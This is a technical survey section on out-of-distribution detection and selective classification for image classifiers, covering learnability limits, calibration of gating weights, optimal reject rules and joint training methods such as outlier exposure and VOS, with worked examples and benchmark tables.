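Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, continue the theoretical work they began in 2022 on when in-distribution data alone are enough to learn a good detector. They prove several impossibility theorems but note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examine which assumptions make the problem solvable.

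In one formal model of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the learner knows a set of possible pairs of in-distribution (ID) and OOD distributions, but not which pair is real. It sees only ID samples and must produce a rule that labels new inputs as ID or OOD. At test time, a fixed share of the inputs is OOD. The problem is learnable if, for every pair in the set, enough samples bring the learner as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. It is uniformly learnable if, for a given target error and probability, the same number of samples suffices for every pair. In the non-uniform version, some pairs may require far more samples than others.

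If the ID and OOD distributions can produce the same inputs, as the two bell curves can, no detector can be perfect. Even if they never overlap, it may be impossible to learn a reliable detector. Suppose the learner has seen 1,000 values between 0 and 1. The ID distribution may cover the whole interval, or it may consist of many isolated points, with OOD values in the gaps between them. The learner can't tell which from the samples, and a rule that works for one fails for the other. According to Garov and Chaudhuri, Fang and colleagues had shown that uniform learning fails in this situation for detectors of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that non-uniform learning fails too, for detectors of any kind.

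In the next table, a distribution's region is the set of places where it can produce inputs.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| The regions don't overlap | No | No |
| The regions are more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and a limit on how abruptly the ID or the OOD density can change | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
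| No overlap, and a convex ID region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | Yes | No, even if the ID region has a limited size |

For the second row, the learner accepts an input only if, given the samples, no possible OOD distribution could have produced it. If the two regions are more than τ apart, anything within τ of a training example must be ID. The learner can accept those inputs and reject the rest, making it a nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed threshold. With more samples, it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs. The third row works because a limit on abrupt changes excludes the isolated points, or prevents the OOD distribution from concentrating in tiny gaps.

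The learner can still need an impractical number of samples. A cube ten times as wide as τ contains 1,000 cubes of width τ in three dimensions, but ten billion in ten dimensions, and in the worst case the learner needs examples from nearly all of them. Using a classifier's features reduces the number of dimensions but can also destroy the gap. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the features of cats and dogs overlapped, even though the animals are easy to tell apart in photographs.

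These theorems don't show that practical detectors must fail. Garov and Chaudhuri write that detection works reasonably well in practice, and suggest that real data may have favourable properties and that the samples are typical rather than worst-case. But without an assumption about which OOD inputs can occur, good results on one benchmark don't guarantee good results on another.

### Unfamiliar inputs and unreliable predictions

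A gate should close when a prediction is unreliable, which is not the same as when the input is unfamiliar. For example, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, and a ResNet-50 still classified it correctly with 98% confidence. ViM scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62% of them. A gate controlled by ViM might therefore have discounted a correct prediction.

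The opposite mismatch occurs with an ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows objects from two classes. The photograph comes from the training distribution, so a perfect OOD detector would not flag it, and it would keep its full weight. However, the dataset records only one label per photograph, and the classifier may choose the object that wasn't labeled.

Yang and colleagues measured the difference by testing the same scores on two tasks. In new-class detection, a score should be higher for any image of a known class than for an image of a new class. In failure detection, it should be higher for correctly classified images than for images of new classes or misclassified images of known classes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over their 13 networks, with ImageNet-OOD as the source of new classes. The last column uses corrupted ImageNet photographs instead of ordinary ones.

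| Score | New-class detection | Failure detection | Failure detection, corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 86.9% | 80.8% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 84.1% | 76.9% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 82.5% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 55.0% | 51.9% |

The maximum logit is slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes but clearly worse at detecting failures. Yang and colleagues traced this to the misclassified images of known classes. Both scores ranked the new classes almost identically, but the maximum logit ranked more of the misclassified images as familiar. That improves new-class detection but makes the score worse for a gate, which would down-weight fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

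MSP's sensitivity to label uncertainty is an advantage for a gate, but MSP still misses confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks, so a gate controlled by MSP would have given both predictions about the same weight.

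## Turning a detection score into a weight or a refusal

The natural choice for a gate's weight is the probability that the input is in-distribution. Bayes' rule gives this probability if we know what fraction of inputs are OOD and the ratio of the in-distribution density to the OOD density at that input.

### The weight from Bayes' rule

Suppose a share *q* of the inputs is OOD, and let *r*(*x*) be the OOD density at *x* divided by the ID density. The probability that *x* is in-distribution is

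*w* = (1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* + *q r*(*x*))

| Density ratio *r* | Weight if *q* = 0.1 | Weight if *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 90 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

An input with a ratio of 9 is nine times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID distribution. But if a tenth of inputs are OOD (*q* = 0.1), ID inputs are nine times as common, so this input is equally likely to be ID or OOD. If only one input in a hundred is OOD, even an input with a ratio of 90 keeps about half its influence. Developers rarely know *q*, and it can change after deployment.

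The law of total probability then gives the probability of each class *y*:

p(*y*|*x*) = *w* × p(*y*|*x*, ID) + (1 − *w*) × p(*y*|*x*, OOD)

The first term contains the model's prediction, which is assumed to be accurate on ID inputs. The second contains the fallback's prediction, which should be the best available estimate for OOD inputs. Suppose the bird classifier gives the mallard in the bamboo forest a 90% probability of being a landbird, and *w* is 0.5. With an even prior as the fallback, the blended probability of landbird is still 70%. If the fallback is instead a second model that gives waterbird a 95% probability, the blended probability of waterbird is 52.5%, and the predicted class changes.

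*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) uses the even prior, which lowers the confidence but never changes the predicted class. The paper estimates both densities with mixtures of Gaussians and makes the OOD Gaussians wider than the ID ones, so the ratio of OOD to ID density grows without limit far from the training data. In one dimension, with both means at 0 and standard deviations of 1 for ID and 2 for OOD, the ratio is 0.5 at the centre and about 200 at a distance of 4. The weight on the ReLU network's prediction therefore approaches zero and the blended prediction approaches an even split, even though the network's own confidence may keep growing.

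### New classes need a refusal

Blending doesn't work for the aeroplane, because any blend divides all the probability between the two birds. If the true class is outside the list, p(*y*|*x*, OOD) is zero for every listed class, and the remaining probability, 1 − *w*, goes to "none of these". With a weight of 0.09, the output becomes 8.6% waterbird, 0.5% landbird and 90.9% neither, so the classifier should refuse to choose a bird.

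Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) show in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a classifier with an extra background class learns exactly this division, given ideal training on ID and OOD examples. They also prove that outlier exposure learns the blend with an even prior in the ideal case. The two methods learn the same weight but assign the remaining probability differently.

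A system that receives both aeroplanes and mallards in bamboo would have to split 1 − *w* between the fallback and a refusal. A single familiarity score doesn't determine that split, because the two kinds of input can be equally unfamiliar.

### From a raw score to a probability

The most direct way to estimate *w* is to train a second classifier to tell ID examples from OOD ones. Its output depends on the share of OOD examples in its training set, so it needs correcting if that share is different in use. If the training set has equal numbers of each and the classifier gives an input a 10% probability of being ID, the OOD-to-ID density ratio is 9. If the OOD share in use is *q* = 0.1, the weight is then 0.50.

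Bitterwolf and colleagues show that scoring inputs by ID density alone ranks them exactly as an ideal classifier trained to separate ID data from uniform noise would. This helps explain why density models perform poorly at OOD detection, since learning to tell birds from noise does little to help a model tell birds from aeroplanes.

A developer who already has a detection score *s* can instead fit a map from score to probability on a validation set with both kinds of input. Platt scaling fits the curve

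*w* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*as* + *b*)))

by choosing the *a* and *b* that minimise the log loss. The Bayes weight has this form whenever the score is a linear function of log *r*. For two bell curves with means 0 and 2 and equal spread, log *r* is 2*x* − 2, so Platt scaling of *x* can be exactly right. If one curve is wider than the other, log *r* contains an *x*² term and no choice of *a* and *b* fits everywhere.

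Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T, with *a* = 1/T and *b* = 0. It suits class probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that it cut one CIFAR-100 network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression, which is more flexible, cut it only to 5.0%. Temperature scaling is a poor choice for a gate because the weight always crosses one half at a score of zero. In the example from Liu and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 image and the house number had negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11, so any temperature gives both a weight above one half. Platt scaling with *a* = 2 and *b* = −18 gives them weights of 0.99 and 0.02.

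Isotonic regression assumes only that the weight never falls as the score rises. It starts with the share of ID inputs at each score and merges neighbouring scores wherever that share would go down. Applied to detector B, whose scores for 25 pictures all lay between 0.92 and 0.99, it gives five levels:

| Score from B | ID photographs | OOD pictures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
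| 0.97 to 0.98 | 6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.93 to 0.94 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

With these weights, the OOD pictures keep 45% of their influence on average, compared with 95% when B's raw scores served as weights. The ID photographs keep 89%. Detector A would get the same weights because it orders the pictures identically. But the bottom level is based on a single picture, and *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression overfits more easily than simpler methods. Merging scores into levels also discards distinctions that might be useful for setting a threshold later. In tests of eleven small language models on two tasks, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that isotonic regression reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to about 5 on average,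 while Platt scaling kept them all.

### Why calibration on ID data is not enough

If the validation set contains only ID inputs, the best-fitting map gives every input a weight of 1. Developers can still calibrate the class probabilities on this data, but that only makes them right on average for ID inputs. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test sets come from the same distribution. A temperature that lowers 99% confidence on familiar birds to an accurate 90% may also lower the aeroplane's 99% to 90%, which is no more justified than the 99% was.

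Calibrating a model on ID data can even make its probabilities less accurate on shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues trained a model to predict clicks on online adverts and simulated a shift by replacing some of the category values at random. On the shifted data, the temperature-scaled model had a larger squared error in its probabilities than the uncalibrated one.

Under covariate shift, a developer can reweight the ID validation examples to resemble the new inputs. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this requires that the relation between input and class stay the same and that the original data cover everything that occurs in the new data. Waterbirds on land might meet these conditions, since the training set contains a few, but the aeroplane does not.

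### Selective classification

In selective classification, the system answers some inputs and refuses the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the refusal threshold changes.

Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs, and its sixth, ninth and tenth most confident predictions are wrong. If it keeps only the five most confident predictions, coverage is 50% and the risk, meaning the error rate among the predictions it keeps, is zero. At 80% coverage the risk is one in eight, or 12.5%, and at full coverage it is 30%. When risk is plotted against coverage, a lower curve is better, and the area under it summarises performance over all thresholds.

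The curve depends only on the order in which the system refuses inputs, so better-calibrated probabilities don't necessarily improve it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling greatly reduced calibration error but did not bring the selective classifier closer to a perfect ordering. As the inputs shifted further from the training data, refusals became less effective at removing errors.

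Calibration matters for choosing the threshold. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of *c*, the expected loss from answering is one minus the probability of the predicted class. The system should therefore refuse when this exceeds *c*, a policy called Chow's rule. With *c* = 0.1, it answers at 95% confidence and refuses at 85%, but this is optimal only if the confidence is calibrated.

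The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls this kind of refusal "ambiguity rejection" and the refusal of unfamiliar inputs "novelty rejection". Chow's rule handles only ambiguity rejection, so it would classify the aeroplane instead of refusing it.

### The best rule for both kinds of refusal

The same comparison of costs gives a rule for both. Let R(*x*) be the conditional risk, the probability that the prediction is wrong if the input is in-distribution. A wrong answer on an ID input costs 1, refusing an ID input costs *c*, and answering an OOD input costs *d*. Refusing an OOD input costs nothing. The expected cost of answering is *w*R + (1 − *w*)*d*, and the expected cost of refusing is *wc*. Dividing both by *w* and substituting the Bayes weight gives the rule: refuse if

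R(*x*) + *k r*(*x*) > *c*, where *k* = *dq*/(1 − *q*)

The rule is linear in the conditional risk and the density ratio. With *q* = 0.1, *d* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, the constant *k* is 1/9.

| Input | Conditional risk | Density ratio | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, familiar bird | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06 | Answer |
| Blurred, familiar bird | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.41 | Refuse |
| Aeroplane | 0.05 | 90 | 10.05 | Refuse |
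| Slightly odd, slightly blurred bird | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.25 | Refuse |

In the last row, neither term alone exceeds 0.2, so two separate thresholds at that level would both accept the input.

*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) and *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) independently derive rules of this form. Both papers show that SIRC, an earlier method that transforms two such scores and multiplies them, is generally suboptimal. Franc and colleagues fix a minimum share of ID inputs that the system must accept, so they can define the best rule without knowing *q*. They also prove that no algorithm can learn the rule from ID data alone for every possible pair of distributions.

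### Plug-in estimators

Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the conditional risk and the density ratio separately and insert the estimates into the optimal rule. Their first estimator needs only ID data. It uses one minus MSP for the conditional risk and an existing detection score for the density ratio.

The second estimator also learns from unlabelled inputs collected during use, which mix ID and OOD examples. A network with one output for the classes and another for familiarity learns to classify the ID examples and to tell them from the mixture. If a share π of the mixture is in-distribution, the second output estimates

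*m* = π + (1 − π) *r*

On inputs that are certainly in-distribution, *r* is zero and *m* equals π, so averaging *m* over a small set of such inputs estimates π. The density ratio is then (*m* − π)/(1 − π). With π = 0.9 and *m* = 1.8, it is 9. An error of 0.1 in *m* would change the ratio by 1, so the network must be accurate when the mixture contains few OOD examples.

Narasimhan and colleagues used a pre-trained ResNet-101 and no OOD training data for their ImageNet experiment. Half of the test images were OOD, and accepting an OOD image counted three times as much as misclassifying an ID image. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for this combined risk, so lower is better. SIRC and the plug-in estimator both use the ViM residual (the part of the feature vector outside the main subspace) as their detection score.

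| OOD images | MSP | SIRC | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 scenes | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| iNaturalist plants | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The plug-in estimator was best on five of the eight datasets and worse than plain MSP on the other three. With a detection score based on the size of the feature vector instead, it was worse than MSP on all eight. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the failures to detection scores that work badly on those images. The rule is optimal only when it uses the true density ratio, and adding a bad estimate of that ratio can make a useful confidence score worse.

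On CIFAR-100, the second estimator was the best method on five of six OOD datasets when a tenth of its unlabelled training images came from the same source as the test images. On Places365 scenes it scored 0.199, against 0.338 for MSP. But when its OOD training images came from elsewhere, it did worse than the ID-only estimator on house numbers, scoring 0.289 or 0.315, depending on the training set, against 0.205.

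### Hard thresholds and soft weights

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified Uncertainty Calibration*, compare a hard threshold with a soft alternative. The hard rule refuses any input that is more unusual than 95% of the ID validation images. The soft method labels the most unusual 5% of those images as an extra class and learns a curve τ that converts the detection score *u* into a logit for that class. The softmax then runs over all the logits, which gives

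log(*w*/(1 − *w*)) = −E − τ(*u*)

where E is the energy. Strong evidence for a known class can therefore outweigh a moderately unusual score. The weight is not a true probability of being in-distribution, though, because unusual ID images stand in for the missing OOD examples.

Across five OOD datasets and four detection scores, the soft method reduced the share of wrongly accepted images in nearly every case, by up to 7.4 percentage points. On shifted images of known classes, where refusals count as errors, it raised the error in nine of twelve cases, by at most one point. It could not make up for a weak detection score, since with the maximum logit the hard rule accepted 85% of SSB-hard images and the soft method still accepted 83%.

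A soft weight is less sensitive than a hard gate to a small mistake in the threshold. Suppose an input should have a weight of 0.55, but the developer's estimate of *b* in Platt scaling is too low by 0.5. The soft weight falls to 0.43, while a gate that cuts off at one half goes from fully open to fully closed. Larger mistakes affect both. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz set their thresholds on half of the ImageNet validation set, and with the Mahalanobis distance the error was 25% on that half but 34% on the other. The soft method lowered the 34% by only half a percentage point.

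A carefully chosen threshold can also fail on shifted data. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested refusal rules for classifiers built on language models, with thresholds certified on ID data to keep the error rate below 5%. The rules refused almost every shifted input. On two of the shifted datasets, one of the models got 30% to 60% of its decisions wrong even among the twentieth it was most confident about, so no confidence threshold could have done much better.

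Soft weights also allow the gate to be trained by gradient descent, which can't adjust a hard threshold because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The slope of a Platt-scaled gate is *a* × *w*(1 − *w*), which is 0.25*a* at a weight of 0.5 and about 0.01*a* at 0.99, so a gate that is almost fully open or closed trains slowly. SelectiveNet, which trains a classifier to refuse inputs, uses a soft gate during training and a threshold afterwards.

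A hard rule is easier to explain and audit than a weight. An operator can see that the system refused a photograph because it was more unusual than 95% of the validation images, and can count how often that happens. A blended output of 54% could come from a familiar but ambiguous bird or from an aeroplane to which the gate gave almost no weight, so a system that shows people these probabilities should also show the weight.

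## Training the gate together with the classifier

A developer can fit a gate to a finished classifier, as with Platt scaling, or train the two together. Joint training lets the features adapt to the gate, for instance by keeping differences that classification alone would discard. The main difficulty is that ordinary training data contain almost nothing that would train the gate to close.

Suppose the system blends the bird classifier's prediction with an even prior, and the classifier gives a training photograph's correct class a probability of 95%. With the gate fully open (at 1), the log loss is 0.05. With the gate at 0.5, the blended probability is 72.5% and the loss rises to 0.32. Opening the gate lowers the loss whenever the classifier gives the correct class more than an even share, and by the end of training it does so for nearly every training image. The gate therefore drifts towards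 1 everywhere, and it will probably stay open for the aeroplane too unless training includes another signal to close it.

### Learning from the classifier's mistakes

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, use the classifier's own errors. They add a small branch that receives the feature vector and outputs a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. They compare the training to an exam in which a student may ask for hints but loses some marks for each one. The hint is the true label *y*, which the training procedure mixes into the predicted probabilities *p*:

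*p*′ = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *y*

The loss for one image is

L = −log *p*′(correct class) − λ log *c*

Lowering the confidence *c* mixes more of the true label into the prediction, which reduces the first term. The second term penalises low confidence, because otherwise the branch could set *c* to zero and copy the label every time. Suppose the classifier gives a blurred mallard only a 20% probability of being a waterbird, and λ is 0.5.

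| Confidence *c* | Mixed probability of waterbird | First term | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.00 | 1.61 |
| 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.15 | 1.23 |

The best confidence for a single image has a simple formula, with a maximum of 1:

*c* = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − *p*(correct class)))

With λ = 0.5, the confidence that minimizes the loss is 1 whenever the classifier gives the correct class at least two-thirds of the probability, and it falls only to one-third when the classifier gives that class none. The confidence is therefore not the probability of a correct answer, and a gate would need to rescale it.

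The formula also suggests why DeVries and Taylor found that *c* often converged to 1 for every image. Once the classifier fits the training set well enough, hints no longer reduce the loss on any image. To prevent this, they set a budget β for the average of −log *c*. After each training step, they raise λ if the average is above β and lower it if the average is below. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 means that a hint reduces the loss whenever the correct class has less than 91% of the probability. Their usual budget of 0.3 corresponds to a geometric mean confidence of about 0.74.

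The budget makes the gate close on some images, but not necessarily the right ones. When a large network learned to classify every training image correctly, the confidence branch started giving low confidence to images that should have been easy. DeVries and Taylor countered this by cropping, flipping and partly masking the training images, so that the classifier kept making some mistakes. They also found that the network sometimes relied on the label hints instead of learning difficult class boundaries. When *c* is close to zero, the loss hardly depends on the classifier's own prediction, so the classifier learns little from that image. They solved this by withholding the hints from half of each batch.

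The branch had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, test error rose by about 0.2 percentage points for each of three networks, but it fell slightly on house numbers. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting a mixture of OOD photographs rose from 92.9% with MSP to 95.7% with the learned confidence. After training there is no true label to mix in, so a system that uses *c* as a gate needs another fallback.

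*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) also trains on the classifier's errors, but limits how many images the network may refuse. A selection head gives each training image a weight *g* between 0 and 1. The selective loss is the weighted average of the classification losses, and the coverage is the average weight. If coverage falls below the target, the training loss includes a penalty of 32 times the square of the shortfall. For example, if four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 and the target coverage is 75%, refusing only the last image gives a selective loss of about 0.13 and no penalty. Refusing the third image as well lowers the selective loss to 0.1, but coverage drops to 50% and adds a penalty of 2.

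| Images refused | Coverage | Selective loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| The worst one | 75% | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| The worst two | 50% | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.10 |

Without the penalty, refusing the third image would still reduce the loss. Training could then shrink coverage to a few very easy images.

SelectiveNet needs another safeguard because the selection head could settle on a subset of images before the network has learned useful features. An auxiliary head learns to classify all the training images, and the developer discards it after training. The share of new images that SelectiveNet accepts can also differ from the target. With a target of 70%, it accepted 77% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and with a target of 95%, it accepted 91%. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by using unlabelled validation images to choose a new threshold.

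After that correction, SelectiveNet made fewer errors than MSP on accepted images. Its error rate was 0.86% against MSP's 1.05% at 80% coverage, and 4.16% against 4.55% at 95% coverage. However, each coverage level needs its own trained network, and each network specialises in the images it accepts.

These tests used in-distribution images. Both methods learn something close to the conditional risk in the optimal refusal rule. They do not directly learn the density ratio, so the weight they give an aeroplane depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

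### A divisor in the logits

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, try to get the signal from the classifier's structure. A softmax gives the probability of each class on the assumption that the input is in-distribution. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(*y* | ID, *x*) = p(*y*, ID | *x*) / p(ID | *x*)

If an unfamiliar image has a 10% probability of being in-distribution and a 9% probability of being both in-distribution and a waterbird, the division gives "waterbird" 90%. The low familiarity cancels. Hsu and colleagues copy this structure by writing each logit as a class term divided by a number *g* that depends on the input but not on the class:

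zₖ = sₖ(*x*) / *g*(*x*)

One extra layer computes *g*, a value between 0 and 1, from the feature vector. The class term can be the usual weighted sum of features, the negative squared distance from the feature vector to a learned class centre, or the cosine similarity between the two.

Suppose the cosine similarities for a training image are 0.9 for waterbird and 0.1 for landbird. The softmax gives waterbird 69% with *g* = 1 and 99.97% with *g* = 0.1. Training can therefore reduce the loss either by widening the gap between the class terms or by lowering *g*. Hsu and colleagues argue that typical images reach high class terms easily, so training has little need to lower *g* for them, while unusual images need a small *g* to reduce the loss. They acknowledge that the structure encourages this difference but doesn't guarantee it.

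Even if the split works, the classifier's final probabilities are not useful as a gate, because dividing by a small *g* makes the prediction for an unusual input more confident. Hsu and colleagues therefore use either *g* or the largest class term as the detection score. Multiplying the logits by *g* would recover the class terms without changing the predicted class.

With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the cosine version detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 95.9%, against 78.1% for MSP and 85.6% for ODIN tuned without OOD data. Both ODIN and the cosine version also adjusted the input's pixel values. The cosine version reduced classification accuracy more than the confidence branch did. A ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.5% to 75.8%, although the loss on CIFAR-10 was at most 0.3 points.

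The method was much better at detecting changes in style than new classes. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object. On sketches of the same objects, the cosine version had an AUROC of 84.5%, compared with 75.5% for MSP. On photographs of other objects, it had an AUROC of 69.8%, compared with 75.1% for MSP. A gate built on it might discount the classifier's correct answers on sketches while doing worse than MSP on new classes.

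### Real outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, supply the missing examples directly, from a large collection of images outside the classifier's classes. For a training image *x* with class *y*, an outlier *x*′ and K classes, the loss is

L = −log p(*y*|*x*) − (λ/K) Σₖ log p(*k*|*x*′)

If the bird classifier assigns 95% probability to "waterbird" for an outlier image of an aeroplane, the outlier term is 1.52 before it is multiplied by λ. The term reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the classifier assigns 50% to each of the two bird classes. The classifier's own probabilities serve as an implicit gate.

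For the two CIFAR datasets, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, after removing the CIFAR photographs. For Places365, they used ImageNet classes outside the usual 1,000. The table gives average AUROCs on other OOD datasets.

| ID dataset | MSP | MSP after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
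| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Hendrycks and colleagues used the same outliers to train an explicit gate, adding a term to DeVries and Taylor's loss that lowers the branch's confidence on outliers. On Tiny ImageNet, the branch had learned little about unfamiliar images from the classifier's mistakes alone. Its AUROC was 63.4%, slightly below the 65.3% for MSP. Training with outliers raised it to 90.6%.

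The outliers need to be varied, but they don't have to resemble the OOD inputs the system will encounter. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at flagging emojis. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of images as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and didn't improve at detecting new OOD inputs. Using CIFAR-10 as the only source of outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped either. Quantity mattered less than variety, since 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as the full collection.

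Outliers that are too easy to recognise cause a related problem, because the network can reduce the loss by learning superficial cues. In the language experiments, detection improved when Hendrycks and colleagues edited the outlier text to look more like the training text. But concentrating on the hardest outliers made detection of simple noise slightly worse.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that it had a negligible effect on ID accuracy. ID accuracy does not cover shifted images of known classes, on which Li and colleagues later found that accuracy fell by more than 10 points. An outlier set may contain images that resemble a familiar class in an unfamiliar setting, and the classifier then learns to assign low confidence to inputs it could have recognised.

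Liu and colleagues also used outliers to fine-tune classifiers, but they trained the energy instead of the probabilities. Their loss sets one limit for the energy of familiar images and a higher one for outliers, and penalises only violations:

L = max(0, E(*x*) − *m*₁)² + max(0, *m*₂ − E(*x*′))²

With limits of −10 and −5, the CIFAR-10 image from the earlier example (energy −11.19) would add nothing to the loss, while the house number (−7.11) would add (−5 + 7.11)² = 4.5. Training would raise the house number's energy until it passed −5. In principle, the network can do this without changing an outlier's class probabilities, by lowering all its logits by the same amount. The developer must choose both limits, and a gate must still convert the energy into a weight.

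### Synthetic outliers

Collecting outliers takes work, and someone has to remove images of the known classes. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, avoid this by creating outliers as feature vectors, without making any images:

1. Fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class, as for the Mahalanobis distance.
2. Draw random vectors from each Gaussian and keep only the least likely ones, which lie at the edge of the class.
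3. Compute the energy of these vectors from the classifier's last layer.
4. Pass the energy E through a small learned function φ and convert the result into a weight, *w* = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E))).

Training adds −log *w* for real examples and −log(1 − *w*) for synthetic outliers to the usual loss. If *w* is 0.9, a real example adds 0.11 and an outlier adds 2.30. This resembles Platt scaling, except that the curve is more flexible and the classifier trains along with it. *w* is already a weight between 0 and 1, but it still needs the usual correction for the share of inputs that are OOD in deployment.

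Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detection, in which a model finds and labels each object in an image. For models trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, VOS raised the AUROC on unknown objects from MS-COCO from 83.7% with the energy score to 88.7%. For models trained on driving scenes, it raised the AUROC from 77.5% to 86.9%. Mean average precision on the known objects did not fall, going from 48.7 to 48.9 on PASCAL VOC and from 31.2 to 31.3 on the driving scenes.

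However, VOS doesn't help if the aeroplane above the lake has the feature vector of a typical waterbird. The synthetic outliers all come from the edges of the class, so training keeps the gate open for typical feature vectors.

ASCOOD makes its outliers from the training images, so it can change the object and keep the background. Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, computes the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the pixels and adds a large multiple of it to the image:

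*x*′ = *x* + α × ∂z(correct class)/∂*x*

The gradient tends to be largest on the pixels that matter most for the class, so in an image of a bird and a lake, a large enough α destroys the bird but leaves much of the lake intact. For datasets with strong background cues, Regmi changes only the pixels with the largest gradients. ODIN's pixel shift is tiny and leaves the object recognisable.

The training loss is

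L = −log p(*y*|*x*) + λ Σₖ p(*k*|*x*′) log(K × p(*k*|*x*′))

The second term is the divergence of the outlier's probabilities from an even split, so it has the same minimum as the outlier exposure term. (Regmi's derivation gives the second term's gradient for each logit as p(*k*|*x*′) − 1/K, but that is the gradient of the outlier exposure term. The divergence as written has a much weaker gradient when the classifier is almost certain about an outlier.) ASCOOD also rescales every feature vector to the same mean and standard deviation, so the network can't become more confident by making the vector longer.

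Adding the gradient to the pixels raises the correct class's logit, so the classifier stays confident about the damaged image and training can reduce that confidence. On a test with unseen car models, ASCOOD reached an AUROC of 91.9% when it added the gradient and 86.3% when it subtracted it. When Regmi replaced the divergence with the kind of energy loss used in VOS, the AUROC fell to 86.5%.

On Waterbirds, ASCOOD raised the AUROC from 77.2% with MSP to 97.5% on OOD images that share the training backgrounds, like the aeroplane above the lake. Accuracy fell slightly, from 93.7% to 93.6% on Waterbirds and from 77.3% to 76.6% on CIFAR-100, but rose by more than one percentage point on the car and aircraft datasets.

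### Random removal

A gate that is nearly always open also leaves the fallback mostly untrained. Suppose the fallback is a second model that trains at the same time, and the gate stays at 0.99 on the training images. The fallback then supplies 1% of the output and receives roughly 1% of the gradient it would receive on its own. When the gate closes on an unfamiliar input, the system relies on a model that has learned little. A gating network that divides inputs among several expert models can leave some of them undertrained in the same way.

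A developer can prevent this by forcing the gate shut on a random tenth of the training examples, so that the fallback must answer alone. This removal doesn't depend on the input, so it teaches the fallback to predict but doesn't teach the gate when to close. MixCEM combines random removal with a separate loss for its fallback. DeVries and Taylor instead withhold hints from half the batch, which forces the gate open and makes the main classifier answer alone.

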